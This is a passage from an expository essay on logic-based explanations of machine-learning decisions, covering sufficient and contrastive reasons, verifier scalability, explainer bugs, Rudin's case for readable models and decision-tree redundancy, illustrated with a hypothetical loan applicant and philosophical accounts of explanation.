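$$\forall x\;\Big[\|x-v\|\le\varepsilon\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\;\rightarrow\;\kappa(x)=\kappa(v)\Big]$$

Here $\|x-v\|$ is the distance between a possible input and the actual one, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. For images, $\varepsilon$ is usually the most that any single pixel's brightness may change.

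This version connects explanation to older research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change a model's answer. A set of features is sufficient within $\varepsilon$ exactly when every adversarial example within that distance alters at least one of them. An explainer can therefore replace a general solver with an existing verifier, a program that searches for adversarial examples or proves that there are none. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) shows that the hitting-set relation between sufficient and contrastive explanations still holds for this version.

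The choice of $\varepsilon$ can leave an explanation empty, however. Let the distance between two applicants be the number of features on which they differ. No single change would get Ana a loan, so at distance 1 no feature needs to be held fixed, and her sufficient reason is the empty set. At distance 2 her sufficient reasons are again {income} and {job, debt}. The empty set correctly shows that her refusal is stable, but it does not explain why she was refused. Two people can also share a distance-restricted reason and get different decisions if they differ enough on other features, which is the problem Bessie and Clive had with their bank.

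*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) applies this weaker definition to networks that classify digits and traffic signs. Its method frees many pixels at once, which requires some care. In Ana's case, freeing either income or job alone is safe, but freeing both lets in applicants whom the model approves. FAME therefore estimates the most that each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead, and frees a group of pixels only if their combined effect cannot eliminate that lead. The table compares FAME with VeriX+, the leading earlier method, on the average number of pixels in an explanation and the time taken to produce it.

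| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, but its explanations were longer on one of them. The explanations may also contain unnecessary pixels, because FAME's estimates are cautious in the same way as the ranges above. Removing those pixels with an exact verifier raised the time for the last network from 7.4 to 138 seconds. The averages exclude pictures that the network would still classify correctly after any small change, because their explanations would be empty. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of image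 network, on a standard set of small color photographs.

The largest network with detailed timings has about 230,000 activations, the units that make a network's behavior nonlinear. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) gave a verifier 60 seconds for each question about this network. Under the usual definition, a pixel stays in the explanation if the verifier runs out of time. This procedure took over seven hours per photograph and kept about 730 pixels, all because of timeouts. Those pixels guarantee the classification, but nobody knows whether any particular one was necessary.

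Their remedy is to report a pixel as unknown when the verifier times out on it, and to let that pixel vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On average over three pictures, the time fell to under two hours, and the program found counterexamples for 467 of about 733 pixels, leaving 266 unknown. The network had also been specially trained to resist small changes, and ordinary networks of the same size may be harder to verify.

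### Applicants who cannot exist

For a loan model with a few dozen features, a bigger worry than size is that the definition counts applicants who could not exist. If nobody has a high income without a steady job, then everyone without a steady job, including Ana, has a low income, and the model refuses everyone with a low income. Once impossible applicants are excluded, {job} is enough for her refusal, and {job, debt} contains an unnecessary feature. {income} is still enough, but {debt} is not, because the model approves people with a high income, a steady job and a debt. Debt is therefore no longer part of any sufficient reason.

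Her contrastive explanations change too. Under {income, debt}, Ana would get the loan by earning more and clearing her debt while still lacking a steady job. Nobody can be in that position, so {income, job} is the only contrastive explanation left.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, show how to build such knowledge into the definition. Let $C(x)$ mean that applicant $x$ is possible. A set $X$ is then sufficient if

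$$\forall x\;\Big[C(x)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\;\rightarrow\;\kappa(x)=\kappa(v)\Big]$$

The solver still looks for counterexamples but ignores impossible ones. Gorji and Rubin prove that every sufficient reason under the old definition contains one under the new definition, so constraints can shorten reasons and never force them to be longer. In their example, a company shortlists computer science graduates by the courses they took. One candidate took probability and artificial intelligence but neither logic nor knowledge representation. Without constraints, the only sufficient reason for shortlisting her is that she took probability and artificial intelligence and did not take logic. Her university requires probability before artificial intelligence, so the reason can leave out probability.

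Some constraints are certain. A birthday falls in exactly one month, and anyone over 30 is also over 5. A constraint about incomes and jobs is an observation about people and can be false. A landlord might have a high income from rent, no steady job and no debt. The lender would approve her under its rule, although according to the new explanation, lacking a steady job guarantees refusal.

Constraints also weaken the test for bias described earlier, in which finding sex or race in a sufficient reason proves that the model would treat two otherwise identical applicants differently. If high earners always have steady jobs, {job} is a sufficient reason for Ana's refusal, but no two possible applicants who differ only in job get different decisions. If both have low incomes, both are refused. They cannot both have high incomes, because the constraint rules out a high earner without a steady job.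 An auditor who uses constraints would therefore have to find two possible applicants who differ only in sex or race and get different decisions before accusing the model of bias.

A sample-based explanation considers only a sample of past applicants, so nobody has to state which applicants are possible. A set of features is sufficient if everyone in the sample who matches the person on those features got the same decision. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025) recommend this approach in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, partly because it doesn't require access to the model's details, which may be sensitive. It also avoids the problem of scale, since checking a set of features means looking through a table of past decisions, however complicated the model that made them.

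A sample can make a set of features look sufficient when it isn't. If every applicant over 25 in the sample happened to be refused, {age} would count as a sufficient reason for Ana's refusal, even though the lender's rule ignores age. A bigger sample reduces this risk by adding possible counterexamples. The reverse mistake cannot happen, because a set that is sufficient for all applicants is sufficient for any sample of them. So a sample-based explanation is a proof about the lender's records, and applying it to the next applicant requires the kind of generalization the logical school wanted to avoid.

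### Choosing among many reasons

Even a simple model can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons for one decision. Suppose a model accepts anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, and an applicant meets all 20. Any 10 of them are a sufficient reason, so she has

$$\binom{20}{10}=184{,}756$$

sufficient reasons, all of the same length. Nobody would read the whole list, so someone has to choose which reasons to show. In this case, a better account would be the rule itself, which fits in one sentence but isn't a set of features.

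Sufficient reasons can also be long. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) name this as a drawback in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* and use a definition that allows exceptions. A set of features then counts as a reason if a large enough share, say 95%, of the inputs that match the person on those features get the same decision. Requiring 100% gives the original definition.

If all combinations of features are equally likely, {debt} explains Ana's refusal at a threshold of 75%, because the lender's model refuses three quarters of applicants with debt. It approves the other quarter, so an approved applicant can have every feature in Ana's explanation. Anchors has the same weakness, although a probabilistic explanation can at least come with a calculated rate of exceptions. That rate also depends on how likely each combination is, and treating all combinations as equally likely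 again counts impossible ones.

Allowing exceptions also breaks the single-pass deletion method, which relies on the fact that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Consider an approved applicant with a high income, a steady job and a debt, again with a threshold of 75%:

- Of applicants with a high income, the model approves 75%, so {income} passes.
- Of those with a high income and a debt, it approves 50%, so {income, debt} fails.
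- Of those with a high income, a debt and a steady job, it approves all, so {income, debt, job} passes.

If the program tries to delete job first, the share falls to 50%, so it puts job back. It can then delete debt and then age. This leaves {income, job}, although job is unnecessary once debt is gone. The program must therefore keep retrying deletions until it can't remove any single feature, at which point the set is "locally minimal". Even then, there may be a smaller set that passes, which the program could reach only by removing several features at once.

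Another way to make reasons more useful is to make them more general. PyXAI, an explanation program from the University of Artois in France, gives reasons as conditions such as "older than 5" instead of exact values such as "aged 25". PyXAI's *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"* gives the example of an imaginary model that recommends a medicine to anyone over 5 who is either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, the shortest reason using exact values is that she is 25, which a doctor might accept. One of PyXAI's reasons is that she is over 5 and at most 30, and a doctor who knows that children must not take the medicine would see at once that the model is wrong.

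Conditions also help with contrastive explanations. "Age" is a correct contrastive explanation for this patient because changing her age could change the recommendation, though changing it to 26 would not. Expressed as conditions, the explanation is that the recommendation would change if she were 5 or younger, or if she were over 30 and vaccinated.

Generality can also be used to choose among reasons. A PyXAI demonstration, which uses a loan model based on income and permanent employment, ranks reasons by coverage, roughly the share of cases they apply to. This would stop a lender from picking whichever reason it liked, but the most general reason isn't always the most helpful. For Ana, {income} covers half of all combinations of features and {job, debt} covers a quarter. A lender that ranked by coverage would tell her about her income and leave out the debt and lack of a steady job that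 could get her refused again.

### Bugs in explainers

All these guarantees assume that the explanation program works as intended. In November 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva reported that PyXAI gave incorrect explanations. A random forest classifies by a vote among its trees, and PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug in how the program handled ties. Because of this bug, some of the reasons it presented as sufficient did not guarantee the forest's classification. The developers judged such cases uncommon, and PyXAI's *Release Notes* list a fix in version 1.1.1.

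PyXAI's developers disputed most of the other errors. Huang and his coauthors had counted an explanation as wrong if it used more features than necessary. By that standard, "over 5 and unvaccinated" is a bad reason in the medicine example, because age alone is enough. The developers reply that it is a correct and minimal set of conditions and covers people over 30 whom the other reason misses. They also say some of the wrong contrastive explanations appear only when PyXAI runs without information about how conditions are related, such as that anyone over 30 is over 5. This defense seems fair for explanations that were correct but not minimal in Huang's sense. It also means a user can't tell what a "formal" explanation guarantees without knowing which definition the program uses.

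The voting bug shows how a valid proof can be useless, since a proof about a forest that settles ties one way may not hold for a forest that settles them another way. Software updates can cause a similar mismatch. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026) describes a team that wanted proven explanations for a heart-disease model built with XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. The public version of the explainer XReason worked only with an older version of XGBoost, whose models might behave differently, so the team wrote its own explainer.

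Solvers have bugs as well. *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging* reports a test of 43 solvers of the kind explainers use to find the shortest or most general explanations. In 100 hours of testing on automatically generated problems, almost all of them crashed or gave a wrong answer at least once. Three solvers that produce certificates, records that a separate program can check, also failed. The test was designed to provoke failures, so it doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use.

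The risk is smaller for a contrastive explanation that comes with a witness, since anyone can run the real model on that case. No single run can confirm a sufficient reason. One option is to have the solver write out its proof and let a much simpler program check each step. Another is to prove the explainer correct, as Aurélie Hurault and Marques-Silva have done for monotonic models with software that checks mathematical proofs. Either way, someone still has to make sure the translated model matches the one in use.

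### Pixels, concepts and words

Ana can understand an explanation in terms of income and debt, but an explanation of a picture may be a list of 225 pixels. A proof that these pixels guarantee the answer "7" doesn't show whether the network responded to a stroke, a corner or the background. Sometimes the pixels form a recognizable pattern, though the definition doesn't require it. For example, De Palma and colleagues show one digit for which the pixels with counterexamples trace how it could turn into another digit.

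In 2026, Jules Soria and colleagues proposed abductive latent explanations, which use a different vocabulary. Their method applies to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training pictures, such as the wing of a known bird. The usual explanation for such a network's decision is a display of the stored parts that matched best. Soria and colleagues found that two pictures can have the same display and still get different classifications, as with Bessie and Clive. They therefore look for conditions that guarantee the classification, stated in terms of the network's latent values, which are the numbers it computes between the picture and the answer.

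These conditions can be closer to how people talk about birds, but the guarantee starts from the latent values and doesn't prove that the value labeled "wing" responds to wings. If the network matched the sky behind the bird instead, the explanation would be logically correct but its label would mislead people. Checking the label takes other evidence, such as tests on pictures with the wing covered.

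For text, the natural features are words. In 2021 Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues computed sufficient sets of words for small networks that classify text as positive or negative. A word can't change by a small amount, so they measured distance between the lists of numbers the network uses to represent words. Their guarantee covers small changes to those numbers, but many of the changed lists don't correspond to any word.

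None of the methods described here provides a comparable guarantee for a large language model. The largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested has about 17 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, while large language models have billions. It is also unclear what the guarantee should cover, because a loan model gives one of two answers, while a language model can express the same answer in many ways and often generates its words partly at random. A researcher could simplify the task by asking which words in a loan application guarantee that "no" is the model's most probable next word, but the proof would still have to cover every text that could replace the remaining words, including instructions to answer "yes".

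## The case for models simple enough to read

A lender could avoid most of these difficulties by using a model that people can read. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it should. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

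### Why a separate explanation must be wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that someone builds to imitate a black box. She argues that any such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box completely, it would be the same model in readable form, and the lender could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell which group her case is in.

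Even an imitation that matches nearly all of a model's outputs can be a false description of how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can partly reproduce a score computed from age and criminal history.

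This argument works against tools such as LIME, which build an imitation of the model, but not against sufficient reasons. If Ana is told that {income} is a sufficient reason for her refusal, she is told that the lender's model refuses everyone with a low income. That explanation is true but incomplete, because it doesn't cover anyone else.

Rudin also complains that explanations leave out too much, and this does apply to sufficient reasons. She says COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but she suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. They couldn't learn this from a sufficient reason for one defendant's score, because a feature missing from that reason may still affect other people's scores. A judge who could read the whole model would see at once that it doesn't include the seriousness of the charge.

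### Three rules against 130 questions

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin compares it with a model that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
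- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the two models have similar rates of both kinds of error on the Broward County data. Users are also less likely to make typing mistakes with the short model. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of a typing mistake, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one.

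CORELS searches for the list of rules $f$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]\;+\;\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of past cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Finding the best list is hard in the worst case, but CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

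The comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. It shows that a short rule can match a secret score, but not that it can match the best complex model. For evidence of that, she cites other studies in which readable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

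Being able to read the three rules doesn't justify them either. They predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no prior offenses, and no arrest for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. But anyone can see this and object to it, whereas the ProPublica dispute was partly about what COMPAS computes.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income and debt. She accepts that the choice of method matters much more for images and sound. Her best evidence for a case like Ana's is a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with one.

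She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the methods her team tried differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which is easier with a model that people can read.

Later claims are a little more cautious. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), which Rudin co-wrote, summarizes research in which a single well-optimized tree can "approach" the accuracy of models that combine many trees, which are often the most accurate models for tabular data. Simple trees are most competitive when outcomes are noisy, as they are when people with identical records later behave differently. A gap may still remain, and for a lender with a million applicants, a gap of one percentage point means 10,000 more wrong decisions. Rudin's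 weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would at least show the size of the gap in each case.

### Readable trees that say too much

The logical school objects that even a readable model needs explaining. Suppose the lender turns its rule into a decision tree that tests debt first, then job, then income. The tree skips the job test for applicants without debt, since it would make no difference. It has five paths:

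| Path | Decision | What was enough |
|---|---|---|
| debt, no steady job | refuse | debt, no steady job |
| debt, steady job, low income | refuse | low income |
| debt, steady job, high income | approve | steady job, high income |
| no debt, low income | refuse | low income |
| no debt, high income | approve | no debt, high income |

Ben has debt, a steady job and a low income, so he follows the second path. If the lender gives him that path as his explanation, he will hear that it refused him for all three reasons. The steady job sounds like a mark against him, although under the lender's rule it can only help. He might also pay off his debt, which would not change the decision while his income stayed low. Like MYCIN's printouts, a path records the tests in the order the program made them, whether or not the decision depended on them.

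Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if some of its features could be dropped and the rest would still guarantee the decision. Three of the five paths above are redundant. Reordering the tests can reduce the number, but every tree for the lender's rule has at least one redundant path. Without redundancy, every refusal path would have to be either "low income" or "debt and no steady job", and the tree would need both because each covers people the other misses. Ana fits both descriptions, so she would have to follow both paths, but in a tree each person follows exactly one.

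The problem can get much worse. Suppose a bank blocks any payment that shows at least one of ten warning signs. Izza and colleagues prove that every decision tree for a rule of this form has a path that tests all ten signs, even though the last one is enough by itself to block the payment.

They also checked how common redundancy is in practice. In 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, between 11% and 80% of the paths were redundant. They then trained trees on a large collection of public datasets with two programs, and on average 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one program and 46.9% with the other. Even in trees that researchers had optimized to be small and accurate, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees, for the COMPAS data, had five paths, three of which were redundant.

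On a lending dataset, redundant paths covered 80% of all possible applicants, but on average only a quarter of the features on those paths were unnecessary. A reader could probably tolerate that, but the redundancy can be much worse in very deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid data had a length of 40, when five or six features would have been enough.

Removing the redundancy is easy, because a program can work from the paths that end in the other decision, as it does for contrastive explanations. With the first of the two training programs, learning a tree took 70 seconds on average, while removing the redundancy from all its paths took 0.06 seconds.

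### Different trees, same decisions

McTavish and colleagues accept the finding about redundancy and treat it as part of a wider problem. Two trees are predictively equivalent if they give the same output for every input. The lender could test income first instead of debt and make the same decisions, but Ana's path would then be "low income" instead of "debt and no steady job". Her explanation would depend on an arbitrary choice of layout.

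Their solution is to discard the layout and rewrite the tree as two short lists of conditions, one for each decision:

approve = (high income ∧ steady job) ∨ (high income ∧ ¬debt)

refuse = ¬high income ∨ (debt ∧ ¬steady job)

No condition contains anything unnecessary, so Ben's explanation is now just his low income. The new form also handles missing information better. If Ben leaves the question about debt blank, the tree can't get past its first test, but with the list his low income is enough to decide the case. When McTavish and colleagues deleted half of the feature values at random from four datasets, the rewritten trees could still classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as the original paths.

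Each condition in these lists is a sufficient reason in the logical school's sense. Rudin had suggested something similar for loans in 2018, writing that a model might contain hundreds of conditions for refusal, but a refused client needs to see only one that applies to her. Ana meets both conditions, but the list is short enough that the lender could show her all of it.

The same paper gives some support to Rudin's explanation of why accurate readable models should exist. She argues that limited data usually leaves many different models almost equally accurate, and that such a large set probably includes a readable one. McTavish and colleagues counted the small trees that came close to the best small tree on the COMPAS data. They found 12,785 on average, 3,913 after excluding trees with a pointless final split, and 2,135 after also counting equivalent trees only once. So there are many different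 trees to choose from. But the count covers only trees with at most three tests per path, so it can't show that any of them is as accurate as a complex model.

Rudin welcomes having many equally accurate models because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. This is less welcome to a loan applicant who is refused under the chosen decision tree but would have been approved under another that is just as accurate. She can read the chosen tree to see why she was refused, but not why the lender chose it.

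Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object to the rewriting method. The method starts by listing every sufficient reason, and they construct trees with very long lists, including one with 41 features and 123 nodes that has more than a million sufficient reasons. They give faster methods that answer the same questions directly from the tree. They also warn that a rule can have several equally short rewritten forms, so a program that doesn't always pick the same one could mistake equivalent trees for different ones. These are good reasons to use better software, but they matter less for the small trees that Rudin recommends, and a tree with 123 nodes is hardly simple enough to read.

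### Has anyone discredited Rudin's proposal?

In 2026 Marques-Silva wrote that proposals to use interpretable models in place of complex ones "have also been largely discredited". He cited four papers, three of which he co-wrote. The fourth, by McTavish, Rudin and their colleagues, recommends decision trees and tries to improve them.

The charge depends on what "interpretable" means. In his 2023 paper, Marques-Silva equates interpretability with explanations that are short and contain nothing unnecessary. Izza and colleagues showed that paths in decision trees often fail that test. Rudin doesn't think a single definition is possible, and asks for a model whose form makes it useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. A tree with some redundancy in its paths can still meet her standard.

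A redundant path is still true. Everyone with debt, a steady job and a low income is refused, so Ben's path guarantees his refusal despite its unnecessary conditions. The explanations that Anchors produced for the pit viper and for most people in the recidivism data lacked that guarantee. None of the experiments on redundancy measured whether people misunderstand the longer paths. Nor did any compare the accuracy of readable models with that of black boxes, which is the other half of Rudin's case.

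The evidence does support a narrower claim in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, that people should compute explanations for readable models too. The survey also questions whether learning the best possible readable models has much practical value, but the logical school's own results suggest that it does. Solvers can find sufficient reasons for trees almost instantly but have trouble with quite small neural networks, so a lender that wants guaranteed explanations has a good reason to choose the kind of model Rudin recommends.

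### Readable neural networks

Rudin's approach is harder to apply to pictures, because a short list of pixels means little to anyone. She proposes copying experts, who often explain what they see by pointing to part of a picture and saying what it resembles. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li, Rudin and others built neural networks that work this way, and Soria and colleagues later studied networks of this kind. To identify a bird, the network scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble its stored prototypes, such as the throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It then adds up the weighted scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total. The matches it displays are the ones it used to make that choice.

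Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. But they are harder to build. Researchers haven't yet developed the tricks that make ordinary networks easy to train, and someone has to work out what counts as readable for each new subject.

Prototype networks are also only partly readable. The prototypes sit at the end of an otherwise ordinary network, which still determines what counts as a resemblance, so a birdwatcher can't tell whether it matched two throats by color, texture or lighting. The display also usually leaves out weaker matches that count toward the total, which is why Soria and colleagues could find pictures with the same display but different classifications.

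## Whether a proof that a decision follows explains it

The logical school and Rudin disagree about which models to use, but both would say that Ana has an explanation once she can see that her refusal follows from her features and the lender's rule. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed a similar account of scientific explanation, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. Other philosophers then found deductions that fit this account but explain nothing. Some of their examples also raise problems for sufficient reasons.

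### Conditions and laws

*Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) retells one of Hempel's examples, in which someone puts a cool sample of mercury in hot water. The explanation is that all metals expand when heated, and mercury is a metal, so the sample expands. Hempel thought that a prediction has exactly the same form as an explanation and differs only in coming before the event.

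One of Ana's two sufficient reasons fits the pattern well:

- Condition: Ana has debt and no steady job.
- Law: the lender's model refuses everyone who has debt and no steady job.
- Conclusion: the model refuses Ana.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) defines a sufficient reason using two premises, that certain features always lead to the decision and that the person has those features. The first is a law about the whole model, and the solver has to prove it.

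Hempel had laws of nature in mind, whereas the lender could change its rule tomorrow. But while the model is in use, the rule covers even people who have never applied, so it determines what would have happened to Ana if she had been younger. A sample-based explanation doesn't rest on such a law, because a pattern in last year's records may be a coincidence, as when everyone on a bus has brown hair.

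Hempel later allowed statistical laws, as long as they make the event highly probable. Reasons that hold for 95% of matching applicants have this form, and in both cases a further fact, such as a debt, can change the probability. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024), Hempel required a statistical explanation to take account of all available knowledge. That would rule out most short explanations of a loan decision, because the lender knows all the applicant's features, which together make the decision certain.

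Sometimes an explanation can't state anything from which the decision follows. On a form with fixed questions, the full set of answers always settles the decision, so at least one sufficient reason exists. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that there may be no sufficient reason for texts and molecules, where one complete case can be part of another. "Great" is a positive review, but it is also part of "not great". If an explanation can only point to a stretch of text, and not say that the review contains nothing else, then even the whole of the first review doesn't guarantee a positive label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined contain such pairs. In one of them, 14% of the molecules are part of a molecule with a different label.

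### The flagpole and its shadow

Using optics and geometry, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the sun's elevation, and this deduction is a reasonable explanation of the shadow's length. The same laws also let us deduce the pole's height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Hempel's model accepts both deductions as explanations. Xu, Wang and Studer (2016), in *A Logic of Knowing Why*, point out that the second deduction gives a reason to believe that the pole has a certain height, but not a reason why it has that height.

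Sufficient reasons have this problem when the solver uses background knowledge about how features are related. Otherwise they seem to avoid it, because they always explain the model's decision by a person's features, so nobody can use one to explain Ana's income by her refusal.

Suppose the lender also records Ana's tax rate and whether she has a professional qualification, but its rule ignores both. Suppose also that everyone with a high income, and nobody else, pays the higher tax rate, and that everyone with a high income has a qualification. Then {lower tax rate} is a sufficient reason for Ana's refusal, and so is {no qualification}, because each guarantees a low income, which guarantees refusal. Lacking a qualification may be part of the reason Ana earns so little, but her tax rate is only an effect of her income, like the shadow of the pole. A solver can't distinguish these cases because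 its constraints describe which features occur together, not which cause which.

The distinction matters when Ana tries to change the outcome. A qualification might raise her income, but persuading the tax office to charge her the higher rate would not. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) therefore offers a definition of explanation meant to guide action. It distinguishes the logical school's guarantee, which holds whatever values the other features take, from a weaker one that holds as long as the other features respond in their usual way. If qualifications reliably led to steady, well-paid jobs, getting one would guarantee Ana a loan in the weaker sense. Such an explanation must also name the features she should not interfere with, such as the job and income that would follow.

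The lender's model doesn't contain the causal knowledge, however, so someone has to supply it. A mistake about what qualifications lead to could leave Ana worse off than a useless explanation would.

### John Jones and the pills

The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that Hempel's model allows irrelevant facts in an explanation. In his example, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and men who regularly take birth control pills do not get pregnant. It follows that John Jones does not get pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it.

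Deletion would remove the pills from this argument, since males do not get pregnant whether or not they take them. Sufficient reasons must be minimal, which Hempel did not require of explanations, so they improve on his account here.

A sufficient reason can be minimal and still explain a decision poorly. Suppose a hospital model predicts "not pregnant" for anyone who is male or takes the pill. For John, a man who takes the pill, the prediction has two minimal sufficient reasons, {male} and {takes the pill}. A program that looks for a minimal reason by deleting facts, starting with "male", will report {takes the pill}. Minimality doesn't rule this reason out, because its single fact is enough for the model's prediction, even though the pill is irrelevant to why John isn't pregnant.

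The logical school could reply that {takes the pill} is a bad explanation of why John isn't pregnant but a good one of the model's prediction, since the model would make the same prediction for anyone on the pill. This reply is fair if explaining a prediction means describing how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, but less convincing if it means reporting what happened inside the computer. A program that checks the patient's sex first can make its prediction without reading whether John takes the pill. Similarly, a lender's program that tests income first refuses Ana before it reads her job and debt, although {job, debt} is one of her sufficient reasons.

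McTavish and colleagues treat the order of the tests as an arbitrary result of layout. That is a good reason to leave it out of the explanation given to Ana, but an engineer looking for a fault would want to know it.

### Causes, patterns and questions

Salmon came to think that an explanation must show some of an event's causes or the mechanism that produced it. By that standard, MYCIN's traces explained more than a sufficient reason does, because a sufficient reason, such as a set of pixels that guarantees the answer "7", leaves out everything the network did with those pixels.

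Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher instead held that science explains by deriving many different facts from a few patterns. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, covers both planets and falling objects. According to Valentino and Freitas, this account deals with both counterexamples. An argument that mentions the pills has more premises than it needs, and deriving causes from effects, such as the pole's height from its shadow, generally accounts for fewer facts than deriving effects from causes.

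On this account, a model's whole rule explains a decision better than any reason drawn from it. This supports Rudin's case for models short enough for people to see the whole rule.

Ana could see the whole rule and still not know why debt counts against her. A sufficient reason takes the rule as a premise, so it can't explain the rule. If the lender trained its model, debt might count against her because past borrowers with debt and no steady job often failed to repay. A solver that has only the finished model can't derive this, just as Clancey's students couldn't learn from MYCIN why young children shouldn't take tetracycline.

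Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, argued that a good answer also depends on the question. In his analysis, a why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives, and a standard for what counts as a relevant answer. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) illustrates the point with the question of why a car is red. In a physics lesson, the answer is the wavelengths the car reflects, but in a workshop that is turning red cars blue, the answer is that nobody has painted it yet.

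Besold and Uckelman think an explanation must suit the purpose of the question and let the hearer act in a more informed way. By this test, "the algorithm output a no" doesn't explain a refused loan, any more than "because I said so" explains to a child why she can't have more candy. They also think an explanation need only be approximately true. The logical school could answer that Clive's bank gave him an approximation, and that he had no way to tell how bad it was.

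### Is contrast built in?

Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* contains the best-known list of what people want from explanations. Mattioli and colleagues summarize it as saying that explanations are contrastive, social and selected in a biased way, and that causes matter more to people than probabilities. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect to hear a few causes chosen from many.

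The logical school replies that its definitions already include contrast. Marques-Silva presents contrastive explanations as answers to "why not?" questions, and Darwiche and Ji derive them from the same formula as sufficient reasons. For Ana, that formula can be written in two ways:

$$\text{low income}\lor(\text{debt}\land\text{no steady job})$$

$$(\text{low income}\lor\text{debt})\;\land\;(\text{low income}\lor\text{no steady job})$$

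The first line shows two reasons, each enough on its own for a refusal. The second shows two bracketed conditions that both had to hold for a refusal. To get the loan, Ana has to make one of these conditions false by changing either her income and debt or her income and job.

The same definition can apply to comparisons between people. Clive may want to know why the bank refused him when it approved Bessie. If he changed every feature on which they differ to match hers, their records would be identical and the model would approve him. So there must be a contrastive explanation containing only features on which they differ, and that would answer his question.

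The definition is too loose for models with more than two outcomes, because a change to any other class satisfies it. Someone who asks why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile rather than an amphibian doesn't want to hear what would have made it a fish. Naming the alternative class in the definition easily fixes this.

Logic helps less with choosing causes to suit the listener, or with the social side of explaining. A program can choose among the reasons in Ana's case by length or coverage, but it has no information about what she has already been told or what she plans to do next, which a loan officer could find out by talking to her. Experiments are needed to determine whether contrast helps readers in practice.

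### Are these explanations abductive?

The logical school calls a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation". The philosopher Charles Peirce used "abduction" for the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would account for it. A doctor who sees a rash and concludes that the patient has measles is reasoning this way. Philosophers also call this inference to the best explanation, and the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be false.

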